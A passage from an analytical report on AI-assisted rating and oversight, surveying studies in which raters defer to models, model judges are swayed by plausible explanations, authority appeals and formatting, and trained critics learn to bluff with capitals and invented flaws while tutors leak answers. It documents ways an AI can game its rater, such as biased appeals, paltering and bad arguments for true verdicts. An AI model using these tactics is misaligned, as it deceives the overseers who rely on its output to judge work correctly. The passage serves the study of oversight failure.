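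The smaller questions were supposed to leave some of the work to the rater, but Gemini often did all of it. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the smaller answers, and in 86.5% of sessions it left no blanks. Raters were mostly reviewing a chain of reasoning that the model had already completed. In one comparison of two chatbot replies, every question that Gemini generated and answered pointed towards its preferred reply. All three assisted raters chose that reply, and all three unassisted raters had chosen the other. The assisted raters took between 57 and 347 seconds, against 27 to 80 seconds for the others, so extra time on a task is no proof that a rater is checking anything. (This item isn't a clear case of a reasoning error, because the recorded answer is the preference of the original user, who had seen more of the conversation than the raters.)

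The help sometimes misled raters even when the model had the right answer. Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director from a puzzle about birth years, but the raters saw only its sub-questions and some of the answers. Each of the three raters relied on a different one of those answers and chose a different wrong director. A developer scoring this item would record that the assistant was right and the rater was wrong, which lowers *q*₁ even though the raters never saw the model's conclusion and so couldn't have rejected it.

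The comparison between conditions is observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people judged the robot tasks alone, compared with 43 who had the smaller questions. Some of the differences between conditions may therefore reflect who took part.

The researchers counted an item as "model wrong" when the model's own separate answer was wrong, but the rater didn't always see that answer. On two of the datasets, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it helped raters. On one of these, where the questions require searching, raters given Sonnet's three answers did 26.3 points worse than unassisted raters, and poor advice could account for much of that gap.

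These problems make the exact size of the fall in corrections uncertain. The direction is more believable because corrections fell with both kinds of help, and because Jain and colleagues found the same pattern when they showed raters reasoning and verdicts. They split a single pool of raters between their conditions and collected the ratings over the same period, so differences between groups are less likely to explain their result.

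### Answering when you know and deferring when you don't

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues seemed more encouraging. People with a chatbot's help did better than either unassisted people or the model alone. Participants reported cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts, and Bowman and colleagues suggested that these strategies had helped.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) analyzed the transcripts and found that longer conversations went with worse answers on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. One might expect the opposite if cross-examination had produced the gains. People sent an average of 4.52 messages on the questions they got right and 5.60 on those they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Each additional message went with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer. The pattern recurred when the experiment was repeated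 with a stronger model.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never evaluates the model's answers. Suppose a rater knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions, and the model is right on 65% of both the questions the rater knows and those the rater doesn't. The rater alone, guessing on the unknown questions, would score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55. Accepting the model's answers to those questions instead gives 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.79, 14 percentage points better than the model alone.

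This rater corrects the model's mistakes only on the 40% of questions they could have answered without it, so the strategy provides no oversight on the questions where people would need an assistant. As the questions get harder, the rater knows fewer of the answers, and the combined accuracy falls towards that of the model alone.

The transcripts don't prove that participants worked this way. A hard question makes people ask more and also makes them more likely to get it wrong, so long conversations would tend to end in wrong answers even if every message helped a little. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy probably contributed to the result. The strategy also doesn't explain the results in the other half of the experiment, in which people answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. They could rarely have known those answers already, and the length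 of the conversation made no difference to their accuracy. In that task, talking to the model may have helped people find what they needed.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own conversation experiment with 192 people and GPT-3.5. The questions had two options and were hard enough that people would do little better than chance without help. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people who talked to it were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better to copy its answers. A second group also read the model's arguments for both options and was right 73% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from the model's own accuracy.

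### Twenty minutes of research

Perhaps these people lacked the time or the sources to check properly. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers both in their main experiment. Over several weeks, each freelancer answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from the constructed language Lojban. Participants first estimated the probability that each of a question's two options was correct. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right, and gave a new estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI and estimated again. Half of the participants also had a list of six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

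GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%. After their research, participants without the list were right on 74% and those with it on 73%. Someone who copied every GPT-4 answer and did no research would have scored slightly higher than either group.

On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer when they read it, and more confident again after doing their research, even on the 12 questions it had got wrong. Their confidence rose less on those questions than on the others, so the research did help them somewhat to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

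Their written explanations suggest why. Many favoured the answer partly because they had found nothing to contradict it. One, who had struggled to understand a legal question, went with GPT-4 because "more often than not, AI is correct". The lists of research questions didn't help much. Experts who examined the lists for the 12 wrong answers thought that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A participant could work conscientiously through most of a list without coming near the mistake, so what looks like verification may have little chance of showing that the assistant is wrong.

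Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate bias from the difficulty of the subject. If an answer is probably right and a reasonable search finds nothing wrong with it, even an unbiased person should become a little more confident. Telling the two apart would require a group who researched the questions before seeing GPT-4's answer, but every participant saw the answer first. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the longer version of the paper, calls for experiments on whether extra time helps or hurts when a judge starts out with the wrong belief.

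Research and quotations both gave raters outside evidence, but the results differed, probably because the fact-checking raters could understand the quotations. Anyone can read a quotation about the vitamin C content of strawberries and see whether it supports a claim. But someone with no legal training can read several pages about the exceptions to the hearsay rule and still not know which one applies. If raters can't understand the sources, an assistant would gain little by supplying good ones, because the raters would accept its answer about as often without them.

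### What model judges write

Researchers mostly have to infer from a human rater's accuracy whether the rater checked the assistant's claim. When the rater is a language model, they can read the reasoning it writes out. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used this written reasoning to examine how weaker models judge stronger models' work. The stronger model solved a programming problem or an abstract grid puzzle and argued for its solution, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In some versions, the stronger model also played a critic, which stated whether it agreed with the solution and argued for that view.

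Elasky and colleagues scored the judges using macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. Of the five pairs of models they tested, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three and made no measurable difference in the other two. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. When only the solver argued, judges became more likely to accept its solution, whether it was right or wrong.

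The researchers then reviewed the judges' written reasoning. Some judges checked what the other models wrote, for example by working through the problem themselves. Others treated it as testimony, summarising what each side said and choosing between them. This table gives the share of *correct* verdicts for which the judge had verified something.

| Stronger model and judge | Solver argues alone | With a critic | Did the critic raise the score? |
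|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | No |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | No |

All these verdicts would earn the rater-accuracy reward. When gpt-oss-20B judged with only the solver present, it had checked something in 82% of its correct verdicts. That share fell to 31% with a critic present and to 16% when each side made only an opening statement. Its score barely changed, so a developer who looked only at the score would not have known that the judge was checking far less often.

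The scores are just as uninformative for the three successful pairs. With a critic present, these judges scored within 3 points of the critic itself, which is close to the exact match that copying it would produce. The researchers could see the judges testing the critic's claims only by reading the transcripts. Even this evidence is limited, because a model's written working may not be what determined its verdict, and the figures for the programming problems come from a sample of the transcripts.

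Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge verifies its claims. They call this a hypothesis because it rests on five critic-judge pairs. Neither condition held in the two pairs whose scores didn't improve. The critics in those pairs were no better than the judges working from the solution alone. That could by itself explain the result, because a judge gains nothing on average by copying a critic that is no more accurate than the judge.

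On a task with known answers, the assistant would be much more accurate than the judge, so the judge's score could rise as the judge stopped checking the assistant's work.

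## Biased appeals and bad arguments for true verdicts

Raters don't accept every bare assertion, so an assistant that knows the answer can get more reward by making that answer more convincing. Checkable evidence does this, but so do biased appeals and bad arguments, which give the rater no real help. A *biased appeal* exploits a rater's habit that is unrelated to the item, such as trusting messages that are confident, long or neatly formatted, or siding with experts and majorities. A *bad argument* offers a reason that is false or doesn't support the conclusion, like the story about negative numbers in the code-review example.

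### How training reinforces an appeal

During reinforcement learning, a model writes several messages about the same item, and training makes those that earned above-average reward more likely. Suppose an assistant reviews many flawed functions, sometimes writing "it is flawed" and sometimes "it is definitely flawed". If raters accept the first version 60% of the time and the second 70% of the time, the second earns more reward on average, so the assistant comes to write "definitely" more often. This can happen even if the assistant has no model of why raters respond to the word.

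The word also makes raters more likely to accept the assistant's mistakes. Let δ₁ be the increase in how often they accept its verdict when it is right, and δ₀ the increase when it is wrong. If the assistant is right on a fraction *a* of items, the appeal changes its expected reward by

*a*·δ₁ − (1 − *a*)·δ₀,

which is positive when

*a* > δ₀ / (δ₀ + δ₁).

Training therefore rewards an appeal that works equally well for true and false verdicts whenever the assistant is right more than half the time. If the appeal raises acceptance by 10 percentage points in both cases, and the assistant is right on 95% of items, rater accuracy rises by 9 points. When the assistant is always right, training favours the appeal that most increases acceptance of true verdicts (the largest δ₁), even if the same appeal would increase acceptance of false verdicts by more.

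### One model arguing both ways

Researchers can estimate both effects by having the same model argue for true answers and for false ones. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, using a quiz of ten two-option questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some of the 888 quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with another person. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

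Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money for persuading them. The quiz takers knew their partner could be a person or an AI and that its input might not be helpful. A follow-up experiment used DeepSeek v3 as the persuader and replaced the forecasting questions with questions on finance and conspiracies.

| Persuader | Accuracy of people working alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer |
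|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 (follow-up) | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued against the truth. People who score 70% alone have 30 points to gain and 70 to lose, so Claude achieved about 41% of the possible gain and 22% of the possible loss. DeepSeek achieved 34% and 23%. By this measure the truth was easier to argue for, even though Claude lowered accuracy by more points than it raised it. True answers may have had better support, or the people who would have answered wrongly may have been less sure and easier to persuade.

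Liu and colleagues also tried to explain why Claude persuaded people more often than human persuaders did. Claude wrote an average of about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for people. It also used more words expressing extreme certainty, like "absolutely" and "definitely". In a statistical analysis that included length, tone and several kinds of emphasis, these words accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's roughly 8-point advantage, and nothing else had a clear effect. The analysis only counted words, so the certainty words may be a proxy for some other feature of Claude's writing. DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

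Over the ten questions, quiz takers became less willing to follow Claude when it argued for wrong answers, with no clear change when it argued for right ones. People followed Claude on 72.6% of questions before they had stayed confident in a right answer it argued against, and on 60.5% afterward. This defence depends on people sometimes catching the persuader arguing for a wrong answer. Raters whose assistant always argues for the recorded answer never get that warning, so its appeals could keep working throughout training.

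### What an instruction to be accurate changed

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it, and then rated their belief again. A separate AI fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false (89% to 94% across the experiments), so arguing against a theory nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

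The first three experiments used GPT-4o. For the first, the researchers removed its safeguards through further training. The second used the standard model, and the third used the standard model with instructions to make only accurate and truthful arguments. The fact-checker, which had web access, also rated the models' claims.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
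|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Without the instruction, the average effects were about the same size in both directions, but arguments for the truth produced large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. However, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and said they had learned more from them.

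The instruction cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and had no detectable effect on debunking. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model refused to promote the theory and often argued against it. When the model did promote the theory, its effect was still only 64% as large as without the instruction. The model had evidently relied on falsehoods to promote the theories but not to debunk them.

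This is good evidence that facts can do most of the work when a model argues for the truth. A model that makes almost entirely accurate claims can debunk a theory about as well as one that invents some of its evidence. The trouble for training is that the reverse also holds. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o made false claims almost three times as often while debunking as it did under the accuracy instruction, and the debunking worked just as well. A reward based only on the outcome would have given the model no reason to prefer the accurate version. (The comparison is between separately recruited groups, so a small difference could have escaped notice.)

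Accurate claims can also add up to a misleading argument. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the model arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the three experiments. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression. A developer who checked every sentence an assistant wrote would therefore not know whether its argument was sound.

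In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 persuaded people both for and against conspiracy theories. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and only 3.6% of its claims in those conversations were false. Training can evidently make a model unwilling to argue for falsehoods. But such a model could still use bad arguments for true conclusions, and the rater-accuracy reward would allow this on known-answer tasks because it requires only that raters reach the correct verdict.

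### When more information means less accuracy

Emphatic words don't always explain persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI persuaders used fewer emphatic words than human persuaders, and that adjusting for this difference left the AI's advantage intact. The number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation accounted for much of the advantage and also predicted which human persuaders did best.

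People in conversation rarely stop to check a dozen claims, even when the claims are checkable, and a model under pressure to supply more of them may get careless. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared different instructions to models that discussed political issues with people. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the instruction to use facts and evidence in those experiments increased both the amount of information and its persuasive effect. But 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. A developer who rewards persuasion could therefore get more claims, with a larger share of them wrong. The same would apply to rewarding rater accuracy on items where the assistant always argues for the truth.

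### Rhetorical bias in model judges

Developers who use a model as the rater might hope it is less impressionable than a person. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 models that can interpret images. Each model saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers kept the answer fixed and varied the accompanying explanation, which was a plain justification, the chain of reasoning that produced the answer, or an argument using one of 41 persuasion techniques.

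| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% | 42.4% |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 29.7% |
| Chain of reasoning | 88.3% | 28.6% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 29.9% |

If the judge is the rater and the answer comes from the assistant, the two columns are the agreement rate *q*₁ and the correction rate *q*₀. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate a judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones from its general willingness to say yes. In terms of the two rates,

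*d*′ = *z*(*q*₁) + *z*(*q*₀) and *c* = ½[*z*(*q*₀) − *z*(*q*₁)],

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means a greater willingness to accept. Putting the averages from the table into these formulas, a plain justification moves *d*′ only from 0.54 to 0.61, but moves *c* from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges mostly became easier to please. Cai and colleagues calculated the values judge by judge and likewise found a clear shift in *c* and no clear change in *d*′.

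The benchmark contained slightly more wrong answers than right ones, and overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. On a set where the assistant is right 95% of the time, the same rates would raise accuracy from 75.0% to 84.5%. At these rates, attaching a plain justification would raise accuracy for any assistant that is right on more than about 54% of items.

To persuade the judges, an explanation had to fit the question and support the answer, but it didn't have to be true. Generic filler made them slightly more likely to reject an answer, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much more likely to. Even on easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93.2% of the time, persuasive arguments lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

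Other models rated how rhetorical the arguments sounded, and these ratings were unrelated to how well the arguments worked. "Threats" sounded the most rhetorical and reduced the rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, while the information-dense style sounded the least rhetorical and reduced it by 14.4 points. A filter for pushy language would therefore probably miss much of the problem.

Two judges were exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro barely responded to the explanations. GPT-5.6 Luna got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though it too became more accepting on a second set of images. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average but not with every model. Explanations can therefore inform a capable judge, but a developer would have to test each judge to know whether they do.

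Irrelevant appeals can sway judges too. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted single sentences into mathematics solutions with deliberate errors. One claimed that an expert had validated the solution, another that about 93% of people agreed with it, and another that the judge had approved of similar reasoning before. All 14 model judges were susceptible, and the best appeals raised the average score on a set of problems by up to 8%. In detailed results for four judges on six sets of problems, the appeal to the judge's past decisions raised scores in 22 of 24 cases, the appeal to an expert in 18, and the appeal to the majority in only 11. The effects are modest and the models are old. The study also tested only wrong solutions, so it doesn't show whether the same sentences would help a right one.

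More recent judges still have biases, though not always the same ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests on current models. The median judge changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain, and GPT-4o changed 8.7 more. Some cues now turn judges sharply against the responses that contain them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of bias towards padded answers fell from 0.547 for a small model to about 0.13 for much stronger ones.

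A cue that sways a model may also have little effect on people. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain text with the same content in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five model judges preferred the markdown version in 73% to 97% of a sample of pairs, while two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average. If a developer removed the biases on a published list, the reward would still lead the assistant to exploit whatever biases the current rater had left.

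A judge's written reasoning may not reveal the biases that influenced the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached false labels, such as "Expert" or "Human", to responses and found that the labels shifted verdicts, although the judges' written justifications never mentioned them.

### Naming the error as well as reaching the verdict

Raters who rely on tone or formatting could ask for a reason, but they may not notice when the reason is bad. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) lists this "fallacy-oversight bias" among the weaknesses that a debater could exploit, alongside a preference for long or jargon-filled arguments. To measure how often raters miss bad reasoning, researchers need arguments whose flaws are already known.

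*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five collections of such material. Four cover medicine, science, theorem-based problems and programming, and the fifth covers law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each contains worked solutions or arguments, with expert notes on what is wrong with them. Reviewers had two tasks. In the *match* task, the reviewer decides whether a solution is correct or flawed. In the *error-grading* task, the reviewer must also say what the error is, and a Claude model compares that description with an expert's.

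The match scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of correct solutions a reviewer approves with the share of its approvals that are right. A perfect score is 1. The other two columns give the share of flawed items on which the reviewer named the expert's error.

| Material | Match, best model | Match, experts | Error named, best model | Error named, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.937 | 0.548 | 80% | 34% |
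| Advanced science | 0.799 | – | 69% | – |
| Theorem-based problems | 0.872 | – | 87% | – |
| Law, sentence by sentence | 0.901 | 0.907 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 0.903 | 0.921 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.936 | 0.940 | 82% | 85% |
| Programs alone | 0.981 | 0.984 | – | – |
| Programs with an argument about them | 0.970 | 0.890 | 77% | 60% |
| Programs with a bad argument for the true verdict | – | – | 40% | 26% |

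On the science questions, GPT-4o matched the verdicts about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but was worse at naming the errors. The rater-accuracy reward depends only on the equivalent of the first skill, which is whether the rater reaches the correct verdict.

The last two rows matter most here. In the second-to-last row, the error-grading figures come only from arguments that reached the *wrong* verdict about a program, such as an argument that a buggy program works. In the last row, every argument reaches the *right* verdict for a faulty reason. The best model named the fault in 77% of the arguments with wrong verdicts and 40% of those with right ones, while experts named it in 60% and 26%. Recchia and colleagues also reviewed common failures and found that both models and people often missed subtle errors in arguments whose conclusion was right.

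GPT-4 produced these arguments under conditions that resemble training on known-answer tasks. According to the longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) started with 650 programs, half of which contained a bug that GPT-4 had missed. To get arguments for the true verdict on the buggy programs, they told GPT-4 to point out the bug, as if its existence were settled. GPT-4 was then like an assistant that has the recorded answer but not the reason for it. Programmers reviewed its arguments for the true verdict on both working and buggy programs and found problems in 323 of 648. This share is higher than it would be on ordinary code because the researchers selected bugs that GPT-4 had missed.

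The 40% and 26% probably understate how often reviewers notice that something is wrong. Experts often disagreed on this task, and Recchia and colleagues caution that it may be inherently ambiguous. The scoring used one expert's description per argument, so a reviewer who found a different but real fault could have received no credit. Ambiguity could also explain part of the gap between the two rows, because a wrong verdict is an obvious error for experts to agree on, while a bad argument for a true verdict may have several smaller faults. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

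### Who would penalise a bad argument?

A bad argument for a true verdict reduces the assistant's reward only if the rater notices the fault and then enters the wrong verdict. Skilled raters who notice the fault will often enter the right verdict anyway. In *FindTheFlaws*, programmers judged about 98% of the programs correctly without reading any argument. If the assistant tells such a rater that a sorting function fails on negative numbers, when it actually fails on duplicates, the rater may well see that the argument is false. But they will also see the real flaw and enter "flawed", so the assistant is still rewarded. A novice who can't follow the code probably won't notice the fault in the argument.

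The remaining raters can refute the argument but can't judge the program for themselves, and even they may not deter the assistant much. Suppose they notice the fault 26% of the time, as the experts did, always enter the wrong verdict when they notice it, and accept the argument otherwise. The bad argument still earns an expected reward of 0.74, compared with 0.60 for a bare assertion in the earlier example. Until the assistant finds a real test case, training favours the invented reason, which is also the kind of fault that reviewers in *FindTheFlaws* missed most often.

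## What models learn when rewarded for another's correct answer

*FindTheFlaws* got its bad arguments by prompting GPT-4, so they can't show which habits a model would learn from the reward itself. The training experiment closest to AI-assisted rating is a side experiment by Kenton and colleagues, who rewarded a critic when the judge reached the true verdict. Researchers have used similar rewards to train tutors, writers of teaching material, and systems that pick out the evidence for a classification.

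### A critic rewarded for the judge's verdict

In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, the critic's reward stopped rising early. To find out whether the critic could do better, they froze the solver, a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and trained only the critic, this time using the recorded answers. They call this run *B-convince*. In the companion run, *B-judge*, the critic classified the solutions itself.

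B-judge learned its task, while B-convince made slow progress. Kenton and colleagues caution that the two rewards aren't directly comparable. But if the judge had simply deferred to the critic, B-convince could have written "correct" or "flawed" and earned about as much as B-judge. The contrast suggests that either this judge didn't defer much, or the critic had trouble learning to classify solutions from the judge's verdicts alone.

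Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be stubborn or noisy, either of which would slow learning. A stubborn judge gives the same verdict whatever the critic writes, so good and bad critiques earn the same reward. A noisy judge changes its verdict for reasons unrelated to the critique, so the critic needs many attempts to learn what helped. Kenton and colleagues left identifying the cause to future work.

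The judge's instructions may also have contributed. The published prompt for a judge who reads a critique includes a warning that the critic has been told to find flaws even in correct solutions. If the judge saw this warning during B-convince, it had a reason to discount a truthful critic.

Another problem with the reward was that the recorded answer covers only the solution's final answer. If a solution reaches the right number through a faulty step, a critic that points out the fault may lead the judge to reject the solution, and the critic then gets no reward. It does better by not mentioning the fault, or by defending the step with a bad argument. Kenton and colleagues note a related difficulty for the judge, who may have to work out the answer independently after finding a flaw in the reasoning.

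They didn't analyse in detail what the critics wrote in this experiment, so B-convince shows that a critic can learn to raise a judge's accuracy, but not whether it did so with better evidence, more emphasis or invented reasons. The judge's written reasoning could help settle this, as it did for Elasky and colleagues. It would be a bad sign if the reward rose while the judge did less checking.

### Capitals and invented flaws

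The main experiment shows much more about what a critic learns, although its critic was rewarded for persuasion. Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems, and held back half of the problems for testing. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the held-back problems on its own. The solver's accuracy started slightly below this level and soon exceeded it. The solver's reward was *r*, the share of the judge's eight votes that went to the solver, and the critic's reward was 1 − *r*.

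| What determined the solver's reward | Solver's peak accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the recorded answer | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training on a judge's votes and training on the recorded answers ((74.7 − 72.6)/(77.3 − 72.6)). The gain is only 2 percentage points, and the figure for the recorded answers comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to the fact that, as training continued, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one. This stability is useful because a developer without recorded answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

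Some of the critiques were good. In one published example, the solver claimed to have found the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. The critic correctly replied that this value would require a certain cubic equation to have three positive roots, when it has only one real root. A judge can confirm this with some algebra.

Kenton and colleagues, in a post about the paper, say many critiques also contained silly, surface-level attempts to convince the judge. The critic used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". The researchers had to limit the visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, because in preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The critic could still reason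 privately at any length, but some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain to the judge.

Bluffing became more common when the judge was less able to check. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Its valid criticisms were nearly all about copying mistakes. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts, but the solver's replies also began to include capital letters and accusations.

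The rater-accuracy reward would remove only some of the incentives for this behaviour. If writing in capitals helps persuade the judge to reject a wrong solution, both rewards reinforce it equally. When the solution is right, the persuasion reward encourages the critic to invent a flaw, whereas the accuracy reward encourages it to defend the solution. At the solver's peak, roughly three-quarters of its answers were right, so the critic mostly attacked correct answers. The accuracy reward would remove the incentive for these attacks, but the critic would still have an incentive to overstate real errors and to defend correct answers with whatever reasons persuade the judge.

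Kenton and colleagues also repeated the training on a fifth of the problems. A solver rewarded for matching the recorded answer now did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones, but this gap grew only slightly for a solver rewarded for the judge's approval. They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses on every question while each problem needs its own mathematics. If the same is true of assistants, persuasive tricks learned on tasks with recorded answers would be among the habits most likely to carry over to tasks without them.

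In debate training, a critic that overstates problems is tolerable because the developers discard it at the end and keep only the solver. In AI-assisted rating, they keep the critic, and people have to read its output.

### A tutor that gives away the answer

A tutor is in much the same position as a rater's assistant, because it knows more than the student and succeeds when the student gets the answer right. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained one small language model to tutor another in mathematics. Working alone, the student model solved about 25% of the problems and the untrained tutor about 66%. After each conversation, the student attempted the problem eight times with the conversation in view. The tutor's reward was

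*r* = *r*(sol) + λ·(*r*(ped) − 1),

where *r*(sol) is the share of the student's attempts that were right. A third model judged the conversation twice on whether the tutor had given too much away and twice on whether its style was suitable for teaching. If all four judgements were favourable, *r*(ped) was 1, and otherwise it was 0. The tutor therefore lost λ points for a conversation that any of the judgements rejected. With λ = 0, only the student's success counts, as in the rater-accuracy reward.

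The researchers tested the tutors on 500 new problems, with a different judge model deciding whether the tutor had given away the solution.

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
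| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Every tutor's prompt included an instruction never to reveal the answer. Despite this instruction, a tutor trained without a penalty for revealing answers gave away the solution three times as often as before training. The student's solve rate rose to about 61%, close to the tutor's own 66%, as one would expect if the student mostly copied.

With even a small penalty (λ = 0.5), the tutor gave away the solution in only a quarter of conversations, yet the student kept most of the improvement. Much of the gain therefore didn't depend on giving away the solution, at least not in a form the judge recognised. The results for λ between 0.75 and 1.25 don't follow a consistent trend, so small differences between runs may be chance.

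The formula explains why some tutors kept giving answers away. Suppose that telling the student the answer raises its chance of success by *g*, and that the judges object to this with probability *d* but accept the alternative. Telling then pays when

*g* > λ·*d*.

At λ = 0.5 and *d* = 0.9, telling has to add at least 45 percentage points, which is easy on a problem the student would otherwise almost always get wrong. At λ = 1.5, telling can increase the reward only if the judges miss it more than a third of the time, because *g* can't exceed 1. A large penalty therefore favours whichever ways of revealing an answer the judges notice least.

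Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues read some of the conversations. Tutors trained with little or no penalty often stated the solution outright or put pieces of it into questions, such as "2+3=?". Their published example of good tutoring, from the λ = 0.75 model, also gives an answer away. In the problem, someone presses a calculator's square-root key by mistake and gets 9, and the student has to work out what squaring the original number would have given. The original number was 81, so the answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor says the answer is 81, reminds the student that it isn't giving the answer away, and praises the student for repeating 81. The conversation looks like guided discovery, but the tutor supplies the answer, which is wrong. A reward for the student's success would at least have penalised the error.

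*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) offers a similar choice of rewards for critics that help a model revise its writing. One scores the critique alone. Another ignores the critique and compares the revised text with the original, giving 1 for an improvement, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a decline. A critic could earn this reward with a false complaint if the writer happened to fix something else. A third covers the whole exchange, including whether the critique identified a real weakness and whether the revision improved it.

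The tutoring results carry over only partly to human raters. The only student was a language model. Its prompt described the teacher as more experienced and advised the student to cooperate, so it may have copied more readily than people would. Nobody tested whether the student could later solve similar problems alone.

A rater's assistant also has a different aim from a tutor, who holds back the answer so that the student will learn. The assistant is there to help the rater judge the item at hand correctly. Anyone who runs the failing test case [5, 5, 3] learns the verdict, so a strict rule against revealing verdicts would forbid the most useful evidence. A rule only against *stating* the verdict would let the assistant ask what the function returns for [5, 5, 3], but it would also allow "Are you sure about negative numbers?" A rater who noticed that the assistant asked such questions only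 about flawed programs could enter "flawed" without checking anything.

### Evidence that works as a code

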